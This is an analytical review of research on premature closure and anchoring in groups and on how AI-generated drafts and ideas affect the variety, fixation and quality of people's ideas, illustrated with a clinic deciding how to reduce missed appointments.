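Groups without a leader can also settle on a solution too early. Norman Maier and his colleague Hoffman recorded discussions in such groups, each with three or four people. For each solution, they subtracted the number of critical comments from the number of supportive ones. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, reports that the first solution to reach a balance of 15 became the group's choice about 85% of the time, whatever its quality. Better solutions that came up later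 had little chance of serious consideration.

At the clinic, 18 favourable comments about text reminders and 3 critical ones would be enough. A memo that lists ten advantages makes that total easy to reach, because members only have to repeat what they have read. Maier and Hoffman counted what people said, so it is a guess that arguments taken from a document would work the same way. A determined minority can also build up the balance by speaking often, since every comment counts equally, whoever makes it.

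The 85% figure doesn't show that the comments cause the choice. People speak well of an option they have already decided to support, so a balance of 15 may only mean that the group has made up its mind. In either case, the group keeps talking after it has stopped comparing solutions, so the length of a meeting is a poor measure of how long the group searched.

In 1960, Maier and Hoffman had groups with untrained leaders solve a problem, then asked the leaders to obtain a second solution. The second solution tended to be better than the first. This is stronger evidence of premature closure than any count of options, because the same people could produce a better answer than the one they had stopped at.

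Maier argues that one dominant person, usually the leader, had shaped the first solution. Once the group accepted that solution, this person stopped dominating and the others could contribute. But by then the groups had also spent longer on the problem and knew it better. Comparing them with groups that used the extra time to improve their first solution would help separate these explanations. If Maier is right, a second round should help less when the first solution came from an AI system that takes no part in the discussion, unless a group member has adopted the draft as their own.

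Maier also advised groups not to propose solutions until they had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. The psychologist Robyn Dawes described one of Maier's tests of this advice in a passage reprinted in *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, an essay in Read the Sequences, an online collection on reasoning. Four people play three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers rotate among three jobs of different difficulty because the most able worker, who is also the most dominant, hates being bored. An efficiency expert calculates that productivity would rise by 20% if the most able worker always did the hardest job and the least able the easiest, and recommends ending the rotation. The four players discuss the recommendation.

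Groups without Maier's rule immediately began arguing about whether productivity mattered more than autonomy and variety. Groups told to follow the rule were much more likely to find a third option, in which the two more capable workers rotate between the harder jobs and the least capable stays with the easiest. This arrangement raises productivity by 19%.

This experiment is the closest in this section to a meeting about an AI draft. The group starts with a competent recommendation that nobody in the room wrote, which turns an open problem into a choice between yes and no. Judged by productivity alone, the groups lost nothing by accepting it (20% against 19%). The better option gives up one percentage point so that two of the three workers keep some variety, and its advantage appears only when somebody asks what the workers want. Maier's rule helped even though everyone had already heard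 the expert's proposal, so a team that has read a draft may still benefit from going back to the problem.

Dawes gave no figures in this passage, and the problem had a neat built-in compromise, which real problems may lack. He often used the rule with groups he led and thought it helped, but he acknowledged that he had no objective measure of how well the groups did.

In another of Maier's examples, a telephone company's repair crews would each occasionally receive one new truck. The supervisor would weigh everyone's needs and give it to one driver, and the others would complain. When crews made the decision themselves, several drivers always traded trucks, so more than one got a better vehicle. Maier reports that supervisors never thought of this, even after repeated attempts to be fair. The drivers knew which of their colleagues' old trucks they would be glad to have. An AI system told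 only about the new truck would be in much the same position as the supervisor.

### Anchors in groups

Counts of solutions don't show whether a group judges the first proposal too favourably. Anchoring experiments come closer to showing this, because the researcher chooses the starting value and can compare groups that saw different ones.

de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, carried out three studies of groups that had to agree on numbers. Groups whose members were cooperating were susceptible to anchors. The researchers considered two ways in which this could happen. An anchor might shift what each person prefers, quickly and before the group has discussed anything, or it might distort the discussion by influencing which information people exchange. They found evidence for the shift in individual preferences and none for the distorted discussion.

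If the same is true of drafts, the chair of a meeting can do less to counter their influence than one might hope. Even a balanced discussion could start from preferences that the draft has already changed, like the five estimates in the clinic example.

People may also underestimate how settled their preferences are. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* cites a case in which 24 people predicted a choice they were about to make. On average, they gave the option they thought more likely a 66% probability. If that had been accurate, about eight of them would have chosen the other option, but only one did. Someone who reads a memo and says they are "leaning towards" its proposal may already have decided.

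#### Why having to explain the process helps

In the studies by de Wilde and colleagues, anchors had less influence on groups with *process accountability*, whose members expect to have to explain how they reached their decision. Accountability for the outcome is different, since a person can try to defend a good result without having thought about it much. *Motivated information processing in group judgment and decision making* (2008) sets out the theory usually used to explain the effect of process accountability. According to this theory, group members look for and take in more new information the more they want to understand the matter, and having to explain themselves strengthens that wish.

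Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*. Groups held accountable for their decision process made better decisions because they handled information more systematically. Groups whose members started with different preferences also exchanged more information and made better decisions. The second result is a reason for caution about shared drafts, since people who have all read the same recommendation are likely to start with more similar preferences.

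These findings seem to conflict, because if an anchor acts on each person before the discussion, a more careful discussion should come too late to help. Perhaps people who expect to explain themselves are already more careful when they form their first preference. In that case, they would need to know before they open the draft that they will have to give reasons, and asking for reasons at the end of the meeting would achieve little. This is an inference from the two results, and it would be easy to test.

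Other experiments on accountability had broadly similar results. Kroon and colleagues, whose work Esser summarises, found that accountable groups had more trouble reaching agreement, shared influence more evenly and made better and less risky decisions. In a second experiment, similar effects appeared in groups of men but not in groups of women. De Wilde and colleagues also found less anchoring in groups whose members competed with each other, though few managers would want to encourage competition to get that benefit.

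#### Whether a group is less anchored than a person

A group's natural defence against an anchor is that each member brings their own figure, which pulls against the one from outside. This defence seems to work only for some questions. In Meub and Proeger's *Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2017), groups were still anchored on questions of fact, but less than individuals were. On probabilities and prices, groups and individuals were equally biased. *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts on use of the anchoring heuristic* reports that groups were about as susceptible as individuals, although discussion moved people's choices further from the anchor. The clinic's decision is more like setting a price than recalling a fact, because no member can know the right answer and convince the others.

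Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, tested whether trust within a group affects anchoring. They asked students which other students they trusted to be competent, and used the answers to form 31 groups of four. In some groups everyone trusted everyone, in others everyone trusted the same person, and in the rest nobody trusted anybody. These groups and 140 individuals were asked about six quantities, such as the price paid for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. They first said whether each quantity was more or less than a given number, then estimated it. Palombi and colleagues conclude that groups centred on one trusted person were more anchored than the other groups and the individuals.

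The averages they report don't support this. They expressed each estimate as a percentile of the estimates from students who saw no anchor, so 50 is the median unanchored estimate.

| | After a low anchor | After a high anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which everyone trusts everyone | 27 | 77 | 50 |
| Individuals | 28 | 74 | 45 |
| Groups in which everyone trusts one person | 40 | 76 | 36 |
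| Groups in which nobody trusts anybody | 40 | 69 | 29 |

The paper's index is roughly the average of the low-anchor and high-anchor figures. That average would be 50 for people who ignored the anchors completely, but also for people who copied them, because the anchors were at the 15th and 85th percentiles. The gap between the two figures is a better measure of anchoring, and by that measure the groups with the most mutual trust were the most anchored. With only ten or eleven groups of each kind, that order could also be due to chance. The experiment does show that all four kinds of participant were clearly anchored by numbers that came with no argument.

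### How many options people find without a draft

Teams without a draft do not necessarily search well. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987), in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, asked people what could be done about realistic problems, including a shortage of parking at a university. They combined many people's answers into one large set of possible actions and compared each person's list with it. Individuals missed many of the good options. If a draft narrows a team's search, it therefore narrows one that was already limited, and a good draft might add options that the team would never have found.

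Jansson and Smith's *Design Fixation* (1991) reports the classic experiment on how seeing an example affects design. Designers worked on problems such as a coffee cup that doesn't spill, and some of them first saw a sample design with known faults. Those who saw the sample produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more features with it, including its faults. Some even used features that the instructions had ruled out. Counting the designs would therefore have missed the sample's effect.

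Other people's ideas can have a similar influence. In Kohn and Smith's *Collaborative Fixation* (2011), people who exchanged ideas by computer covered fewer kinds of idea than the same number of people working alone, and their suggestions resembled those they had just read. Taking a break reduced the effect. This fits the account of memory search described earlier.

A spoken meeting also tends to produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this the following year by giving people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. Nominal groups, formed by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups.

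Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987) tested three explanations for this. Members might contribute less because others would do the work, hold back for fear of criticism, or lose ideas while they waited to speak. Waiting, which the researchers called *production blocking*, had by far the largest effect. In the decisive experiment, people sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time, even when they couldn't hear what the others were saying.

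Discussing a draft blocks people in this sense, though reading it doesn't. While one person at the clinic explains what is wrong with the budget, the other five can't mention evening appointments, and some of them will have forgotten the idea by the time it is their turn. The feeling of progress described earlier may keep the group from noticing that it has lost ideas.

#### Working alone before the meeting

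If people lose ideas by waiting and drift towards what they have just heard, they should do better by writing down their own ideas first. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. Both kinds of group had the same total time. Groups whose members began alone had more ideas, and better ones on average, and were also better at recognising which of their ideas were good. Building on other people's suggestions, which brainstorming manuals recommend, did not lead to more or better ideas.

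Their paper also offers a useful theory. An organisation that will carry out only one idea cares about the best one, and the quality of that idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it. If a source of suggestions doubles the number of ideas from 10 to 20 but cuts the standard deviation of their quality by a fifth, the best idea will on average be 0.8 × 1.87, or 1.50, of the original standard deviations above the mean. That is slightly below the 1.54 expected from 10 ideas, so the extra ideas bring no gain. If the suggestions also raise average quality by half an original standard deviation, the figure rises to 2.00 above the original mean.

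This explains how product ideas from GPT-4 could be so alike and still include most of the best-rated ones. An early draft that makes a team's other ideas less varied may still be worth having if it raises their average quality enough and the team can pick out the best idea at the end. The calculation assumes that it can. Girotra and colleagues measured this ability separately and found that groups were worse at it when they had worked together from the start.

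### From a leader's proposal to an AI draft

Leana's teams accepted solutions they privately doubted, presumably because a leader was present. An AI system can't take offense or penalize anyone, so this kind of compliance should be weaker with an AI draft. But a person usually circulates the draft. At the clinic, the manager asked for the memo and chose to show it to the team, so members may reasonably treat it as the manager's preference and defer to it as they would to the manager.

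The other effects don't seem to require differences in rank. Maier found early closure in groups without leaders, and the anchors that moved estimates were just numbers on a page. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that the first speaker can have more influence on a group's consensus than the other members, even when they are all equals and reason fairly well. When a team reads a memo before anyone talks, the memo is in the first speaker's position.

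The effect of length and fluency is harder to judge, because participants in these experiments saw a number, a sketch, a one-line idea or a short recommendation. The clinic's memo has four pages, with reasons, a budget and a timetable. This gives people more favourable points to repeat, more details to copy and more sentences to correct before they consider other options. Yet a detailed proposal is also easier to check than a leader's hunch. If the memo assumes that most patients miss appointments because they forget, a nurse who knows that many of them can't get time off work can challenge that assumption and suggest evening appointments. She can do so without embarrassing a colleague, since nobody in the group wrote the memo.

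Researchers could help show which of these influences matters most by giving some teams an AI draft from their manager and other teams the same text from a junior colleague. If compliance is the main problem, teams that receive it from their manager should raise fewer alternatives. If the draft works mainly by shifting each reader's first preference, as the anchors did in the studies by de Wilde and colleagues, the sender should make little difference.

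## Experiments on individuals who are shown AI ideas

In most experiments on early proposals, participants were influenced by a text and by their colleagues at the same time. Researchers who study AI ideas usually test people individually and compare the work of those who see AI material with the work of those who don't. The results conflict, partly because the people without AI sometimes saw other people's ideas and sometimes had only their own.

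### AI images and copied features

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues added AI to the classic experiment on design fixation. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone first saw the same sample character, a robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. Twenty people then worked without help, twenty could use Google's image search, and twenty could use Midjourney, an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions.

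The researchers' estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people had no help, 4.6 when they had image search and 4.9 when they had Midjourney. The evidence that both tools increased fixation is strong, but the difference between them is small. Much of the effect may therefore come from looking at pictures of any kind.

The other results are similar but weaker. People with Midjourney drew 4.6 sketches each, fewer than people without help, but the researchers put the probability of a real reduction at only 76%. They put the probability of a reduction in variety, the number of different types of sketch a person drew, at 86%. Originality, scored higher when fewer other participants had the same type of idea, very probably fell, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image search reduced the number of sketches more than Midjourney did. After the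 researchers accounted for the time spent looking for pictures, Midjourney had no clear effect on the number of sketches.

The participants used the version of Midjourney that was standard in May 2023. Today's image generators may follow unusual requests better, but the way people phrase their requests may have changed less. Two thirds of the participants' 117 requests either borrowed words from the assignment, such as "kind" and "caring", or mentioned robots, so the participants had narrowed their search before the AI system produced anything. Of the 468 pictures they got back, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the sample. Similarly, a manager who asks an AI system how to remind patients about their appointments will get a memo about reminders.

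When the latest pictures contained more of the sample's features, the next sketch tended to contain more of them too (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that people copied the pictures, since someone who already has a robot in mind will both ask for robots and draw them. But some participants said they had copied what they saw and then adjusted it.

Others moved away from the sample but became fixated on the AI's pictures, which the researchers call *fixation displacement*. One person typed "goddess", received pictures of women and drew three similar women's faces. These sketches were scored as hardly fixated because the score measured only likeness to the sample robot. The experiment may therefore understate how closely people followed the AI. Similarly, a team that asks for an AI draft to get away from last year's plan could become fixated on the draft instead.

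### Editing a list instead of writing one

A classroom exercise by Brian Uzzi, a professor at the Kellogg School of Management, comes closer to editing a draft. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes how he gave students four minutes to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Their average score almost exactly matched a chatbot's. When students could instead start from the chatbot's list and edit it, most stopped after about a minute and changed only a few words.

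Uzzi sees this as anchoring. Keeping the list could also have been a sensible way to save time, because a student who did so got an average score in a quarter of the time. The students with the most to gain from rewriting it would have been the few who could write much better lists than the chatbot's, and they may not have known they could. The article doesn't give the number of students or of changes. The experiment also had no group that edited a classmate's list, so the students might have left any list of ten acceptable words alone.

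Uzzi advises asking a chatbot how to approach a problem instead of asking for the answer. For the word test, the chatbot suggested choosing ten broad categories and then one word from each, and he says scores rose steeply when people did this. Teams also did better when they asked for an approach than when they asked for words.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a list of strategies from a language model, some saw a list of ideas from the model, and some saw nothing. The strategy group produced ideas that were more alike than those of either other group, while seeing a list of ideas made no detectable difference. Over successive rounds, each person's ideas became less diverse in both groups with AI but not in the group without it. Uzzi's method may have worked because choosing ten categories forces people to spread out their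 ideas, whereas a strategy such as "think about what patients forget" would steer them toward similar ones.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a finished draft. Anyone can replace one word in a list of ten without changing the others. In the clinic's memo, the budget and the timetable both depend on text reminders, so replacing the main proposal means rewriting nearly everything. People might stop even sooner with a draft than with a list for this reason. But a memo also gives reasons, which a reader can examine and reject.

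### Better for each person, more alike for everyone

Another kind of narrowing, separate from how widely one person searches, appears only when researchers compare many people's work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote on their own.

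Terwiesch and colleagues describe a similar finding by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, who in 2025 reanalysed an experiment by Lee and Chung in which participants used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as thinking of a gift. Lee and Chung designed the experiment to measure individual creativity, and they published a reply to the reanalysis.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared people's ideas with AI ideas in five datasets from four studies. The table shows the average similarity between ideas, so a higher number means less diversity. Where they tested several ways of prompting the AI, the table gives the range.

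| Task | Ideas from people | Ideas from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Problems that a sustainable business could solve | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Solutions to such problems | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| A test of creative thinking about consequences | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The AI ideas were more alike every time, although the difference was small for unusual uses, where the model was the old GPT-3. This is consistent evidence about the ideas an AI system supplies, but weaker evidence about what people do with them, because Terwiesch and colleagues did not study people generating ideas with AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch are three of the six authors, so the two analyses are not independent.

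AI ideas can improve people's work on average while making it less varied as a whole. Suppose ten clinics each carry out one plan to fill their appointments. If each clinic thinks of its own plan, the plans' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. If all ten ask an AI system, they get the same plan, which is worth 65. Each clinic gains 15 points on average, so it has good reason to be pleased with the AI's plan.

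After a year, the health ministry tells all the clinics to adopt whichever plan worked best. The best of ten independent plans is worth 91 on average, but if all the clinics use the AI plan, the ministry can recommend only that one, which is worth 65. A clinic that writes its own plan scores 15 points lower on average in the first year, and the benefit goes mostly to the other nine. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma for this reason.

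The dilemma is milder if only some clinics use AI. If five use the AI plan and five make their own, the best plan is worth about 85 on average, so the ministry still learns most of what it could have learned from ten independent plans. Little is lost, too, if the AI plan is worth 95 or if nobody compares the clinics' results afterwards. All the AI plans in this example are identical, which is an exaggeration, since the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were only more alike.

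Diversity across teams can fall here without premature closure in any meeting, as with the ten clinics that all discussed the same five options. Teams can also close prematurely and still differ from one another, since ten teams that each stop at their own first idea may try ten different things.

### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct contrary evidence. The study collected 3,414 responses from 844 volunteers, who thought of creative uses for common objects such as a tire. Before answering, participants ranked example ideas by creativity. The examples included no AI ideas, a few or many, and these were sometimes labelled as AI. The remaining examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass through chains of up to 20 people.

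Seeing many AI ideas made people's ideas more diverse as a group, with or without the label. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the group without AI and 1 means every value is higher, the effects were 0.31 and 0.26. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. The ideas did not become more or less creative.

When people saw only other people's ideas, their own ideas grew more alike as the chain went on, much as Kohn and Smith's participants drifted towards the suggestions they had just read. This convergence disappeared in the chains with many AI ideas, apparently because those ideas came from outside the chain.

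The difference in comparison groups may explain much of the conflict with Doshi and Hauser. Their comparison group wrote stories without seeing other people's ideas, and it is hard to get more variety than ten people produce independently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group was already copying from one another. A meeting is more like the second case, so AI ideas could broaden a discussion that keeps returning to the same points. But a single draft wouldn't necessarily do this, since the participants who benefited saw a mixture of ideas from people and AI, and no one recommended any of them. The participants also read ideas that ChatGPT had produced in advance, rather than asking for their own. Since they gave only one answer per object, the experiment cannot show whether anyone searched more widely.

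When people who rated their own creativity low saw many AI ideas, they imitated them less if the ideas were labeled as AI-generated. People who considered themselves very creative adopted AI ideas to the same extent with or without the label. Telling a team that an AI system wrote the draft might therefore make some members more independent, but probably not those who are confident in their own creativity.

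#### ChatGPT compared with training in reasoning

A second experiment found no loss of diversity on a task much closer to writing a memo. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), 1,053 first-year university students wrote up to 180 words of advice on how a university shop could reach more former students. Some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), some first had short training in causal reasoning, and others had both or neither. The training taught students to explain why a measure would work and to state what would show that it didn't.

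| | ChatGPT | Causal training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas in a student's advice | clear increase | smaller increase |
| Variety within a student's advice | small increase | clear increase |
| Difference from other students' advice | no clear change | increase |
| Graders' score | clear increase | no increase |

ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1 for students with neither ChatGPT nor the training. Students who had both kept the extra variety that the training produced, so ChatGPT didn't stop them from using what they had learned.

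The lack of convergence is surprising, because students with ChatGPT also wrote advice that was closer to the recommendations of three experts. One possible reason is that the researchers compared only the core ideas of the students' answers. Another is that beginners who read the same short case think of the same obvious measures even without ChatGPT, which leaves little diversity to lose. The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned conditions to only 13 whole classes rather than to individual students. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

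Grading can also encourage sameness. Graders gave more points for additional ideas and fewer for advice that differed from what other students wrote. They used a detailed marking scheme based on standard marketing criteria, and the unusual advice may have been worse. But if a manager judges proposals the same way, staff have good reason to submit the conventional one, whether or not they used AI.

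Nobody in these experiments on stories, objects and the university shop had to agree on an option with other people. In a real group, one nurse who knows why patients miss their appointments might overturn a conventional plan. The group might also drop her suggestion because five people have read the same memo and she is the only one who disagrees. Experiments on individuals can't show which outcome is more common.

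### Why separate requests bring similar answers

People who use AI may converge because they treat its suggestions the same way, or because the suggestions are already similar. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that AI models themselves have a design fixation. Ten novice designers used ChatGPT and Midjourney to produce 96 office chair designs. One asked for a chair on the theme of "cloud", wanting something soft and cosy, but got descriptions of sleek technology offices. Requests involving an LED light, a feather and a spider's net produced pictures with similar colours. Seven of the ten designers noticed repetition in ChatGPT's output, and eight noticed it in Midjourney's.

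Chen and colleagues compared the designs with 105 chairs from Red Dot, an international design competition. The AI pictures were more alike in shape and colour, and slightly more alike in texture. In the written descriptions, 68% of ChatGPT's keywords did not appear in the Red Dot texts, while 78% of the Red Dot keywords did not appear in ChatGPT's. The researchers take this as a sign of greater human diversity. However, the two vocabularies share 86 words, so the percentages differ only because the Red Dot vocabulary is larger. The Red Dot texts also contained more keywords overall. Competition entries are a demanding standard, since designers have months to work on them and try to stand out.

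Nearly all the designers added to the sameness by copying ChatGPT's descriptions into Midjourney unchanged, and some paid little attention to what they were copying.

Data from Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that AI ideas are most repetitive when each one comes from a new session. When GPT-4o produced product ideas in batches of 100, their mean pairwise distance was 0.68, compared with 0.77 for people's ideas. When the researchers started a new session for every idea, the distance fell to 0.45. A model that has just proposed a desk lamp can propose something else next, but in a new session it has no record of the lamp and may propose it again. Ten managers who each ask for one plan are also using separate sessions, so their plans may repeat one another in the same way.

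A difference in method can explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether newer models repeat themselves less. Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas produced in batches and found that most models released after GPT-4 produced more diverse ideas, although they tested none newer than early 2025. Deng and colleagues compared first ideas from separate sessions and found the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol more repetitive than GPT-4o. A model could get better at varying a long list and still begin every list in the same way. The first answer matters more for AI drafts, because a draft usually contains only one main proposal.

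Asking AI for bolder ideas may not make them more varied. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o revise each of 100 product ideas twice to make it bolder, the ideas became more alike, with many of the products gaining a scent.

#### The same strategy for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested AI advice on business strategy, which is closer than products or chairs to the decisions managers usually put in a memo. They asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to choose between two opposing strategies in each of seven areas, and repeated every question 50 times. Almost all the models tended to choose offering something distinctive over competing on price, using AI to support workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term results. The researchers call this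 fashionable advice "trendslop".

In more than 15,000 further trials with ChatGPT, the researchers varied how they asked the question, for example by requesting lists of pros and cons or promising a reward for success. No change in wording reduced the share of favoured answers by even 2% for the choices about distinctiveness and about replacing workers. The other five preferences shifted by 22% on average, mostly because the researchers had reversed the order of the two options. In over 15,000 trials with different industries and company descriptions, the answers shifted by 11% on average, sometimes towards the usual preference and sometimes away from it.

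Consistent advice can be good advice, because if most companies should avoid competing on price, a good adviser would say so most of the time. Romasanta and colleagues had no record of which strategy would have succeeded, so they measured how often the models agreed, not how often they were wrong. They do point out that companies such as Walmart and Costco have done very well with low prices. The small effect of context is more worrying, because the right advice for a technology start-up should sometimes differ from the right advice for a traditional construction company.

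Using several models would not solve this problem, since they mostly share the same preferences. It also adds little diversity to product ideas. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models had a mean distance of 0.76, almost the same as the most diverse single model in the mixture. A clinic that receives similar memos from three AI systems may therefore take their agreement as confirmation, even though the memos may be similar only because the models learned from similar texts.

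When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both strategies at once. They warn that companies that try to do both often fail at both. Such an answer also leaves a team in a meeting not knowing which option it would choose if it could afford only one, for example when a memo recommends both text reminders and evening appointments.

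## Experiments on individuals that vary when AI comes in

People who read an AI's ideas may end up with similar ones because the ideas were good, or because they read them before thinking of any themselves. Comparing people who have AI with people who don't can't separate these explanations, but giving people the same AI help at different times can. The timing is also easy to change in practice, since the clinic's manager could hand out the same memo twenty minutes into the meeting.

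At least four experiments have varied when AI comes in for people working alone. In two of them, people who thought first stayed further from the AI's ideas. It is much less clear whether they also considered a wider range of options. Thinking first sometimes had drawbacks.

### How closely people follow the AI

Qin and colleagues ran the simplest comparison. They asked 60 writers to find at least three arguments for a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse, without having to check whether the arguments were true. Both groups had GPT-4, but the human-first group could open it only after saving three ideas. The AI-first group's arguments overlapped more with GPT-4's, with an average score of 0.899 against 0.648 for the human-first group (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 times in 1,000).

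The paper gives a test statistic of t = 4.778 for this comparison, which must be a mistake. The reported averages and standard deviations, with 30 people in each group, give

t = (0.899 − 0.648) / √(0.404²/30 + 0.250²/30) = 2.89

A t of 2.89 fits the reported p value and effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, whereas the printed t of 4.778 would imply a p value below 0.0001. The evidence still supports the finding, but less strongly than the printed t would.

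The overlap score also rises with the number of ideas the model gave a writer, and it can exceed 1. For each of the writer's ideas, the researchers computed the cosine with every idea the model had given that writer, squared these cosines, added them up and took the square root. An idea with a cosine of 0.3 to every AI idea therefore scores 0.6 if there are four AI ideas and 0.9 if there are nine. People who asked the model for more ideas would get a higher score even if they copied no more closely, and the AI-first group had more opportunity to ask. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used embeddings instead of word overlap, but they combined the similarities in the same way.

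Even if we take the score at face value, thinking first may have protected only the ideas that people wrote before they saw the model's. Suppose a writer has three early ideas that score 0.4 and adds three more that score 0.9, as high as the AI-first group's. The average is 0.65, almost exactly the human-first group's score. Protecting only the early ideas could still be enough for the clinic. If somebody writes down evening appointments before the memo arrives, the idea is on the list even if everything added later closely follows the memo.

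In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes. In the second round, participants could refine their ideas or add new ones. Some saw two or three short suggestions from GPT-4 at the start of the first round. Others saw the same suggestions at the start of the second, which let the researchers see how people's ideas changed when the AI's arrived. A control group saw none. Half of those who saw the suggestions saw them under the heading "AI-generated ideas", and the rest under "Ideas from others".

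The researchers used embeddings to measure the distance between each answer and the AI's suggestions. The final answers of people who saw labelled suggestions early were closest to the AI's text, at an average distance of 0.59, compared with 0.84 in the control group. People who saw suggestions late moved towards the AI's text between the two rounds, by as much as 0.23, but ended up further from it than the early groups did. Fan and colleagues report that late suggestions caused a "pivot" and encouraged more divergent thinking, though "divergent" here refers only to this greater final distance.

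They may not have ended up much further away, either. Everyone who saw labelled suggestions, early or late, had an average distance of 0.61. Since the early group averaged 0.59, the late group must have averaged about 0.63. The label seems to have mattered more than the order, because people who thought the suggestions came from "others" had an average distance of 0.73. (Of these people, 64% suspected an AI system anyway.)

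Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite: in their experiment, labels made people who doubted their own creativity imitate AI ideas less. One of Fan and colleagues' participants said the label had made them both more curious and more critical, and perhaps either reaction can be the stronger one. A manager who labels a memo "drafted by AI" can't be sure whether the label will make the team follow the draft more or less closely.

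### How many ideas people have before they stop

In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the AI-first group submitted 3.9 ideas on average and the human-first group 5.6. The difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the data are compatible with anything from practically no difference to about 3.5 extra ideas in the human-first group. The number of ideas also varied almost twice as much in that group, so a few very productive people may account for much of the gap.

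Qin and colleagues go further than their results when they write in their abstract that using the model from the beginning reduced the number of original ideas. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison counted every distinct idea a person submitted, including any the model had helped with, rather than only original ideas. The effect may still be real, because with 30 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and this one was 0.49.

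The time people took bears more directly on premature closure, because they chose when to submit. The AI-first group stopped after 9.6 minutes on average and the human-first group after 11.9. At the AI-first group's pace, people would have produced about 4.8 ideas in 11.9 minutes, so the extra time could account for about half of the gap in the number of ideas. Thinking first may have helped partly by keeping people working longer. But the difference in time could be due to chance, and some of it may only reflect how long it takes to write three ideas without help.

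The AI-first group's average of 3.9 was not far above the required minimum of three. In an example from the paper, the model gave one of these writers nine ideas and the writer submitted three. The other six may have been weak or repetitive, but the writer didn't stop for lack of material.

Qin and colleagues propose a psychological explanation. On seven-point scales, the AI-first group reported feeling less control over the work (3.4 against 4.4) and less ownership of the result (4.0 against 5.0). One of them commented, "The AI did all the writing". In the researchers' statistical model, feeling in control gives people a stronger sense of ownership, which makes them more confident of their creativity, and that confidence leads them to produce more ideas.

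Cause and effect in the last step could just as well be reversed, with writing more ideas making participants more confident. Participants rated their confidence after the task, partly by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I had a lot of good ideas during the task". Someone who had just written eight ideas would naturally agree. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure confidence before people finish writing, or change it directly.

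### Better answers now or later

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, AI improved people's final answers whenever it arrived, but more when it arrived early, which makes thinking first less attractive. Three experts rated the answers on seven-point scales. People who had seen labelled suggestions early got the highest average, 6.01, and the control group got the lowest, 4.94. Both late groups scored between the early groups and the control group.

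The early groups may have done better partly because they had the suggestions for twice as long. People who saw labelled suggestions early scored about 5.84 after one round with them. The control group scored 4.80 after the first round. If the late groups started from that level, their improvement of up to 0.88 would have brought them to about 5.7 after one round with the suggestions. On this rough calculation, the order made little difference to quality. A fairer test would give everyone the same amount of time with the AI.

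The experts' separate ratings of novelty, usefulness and originality are also a little puzzling. The groups differed clearly in novelty and usefulness but not in originality (p = 0.358), although "novelty" and "originality" mean nearly the same thing. The AI suggestions had scored 5.3 for creativity before the experiment, so people could have raised their marks by including them. And because the experts judged each answer as a whole, a high score could go to one well-developed proposal or to several different ones.

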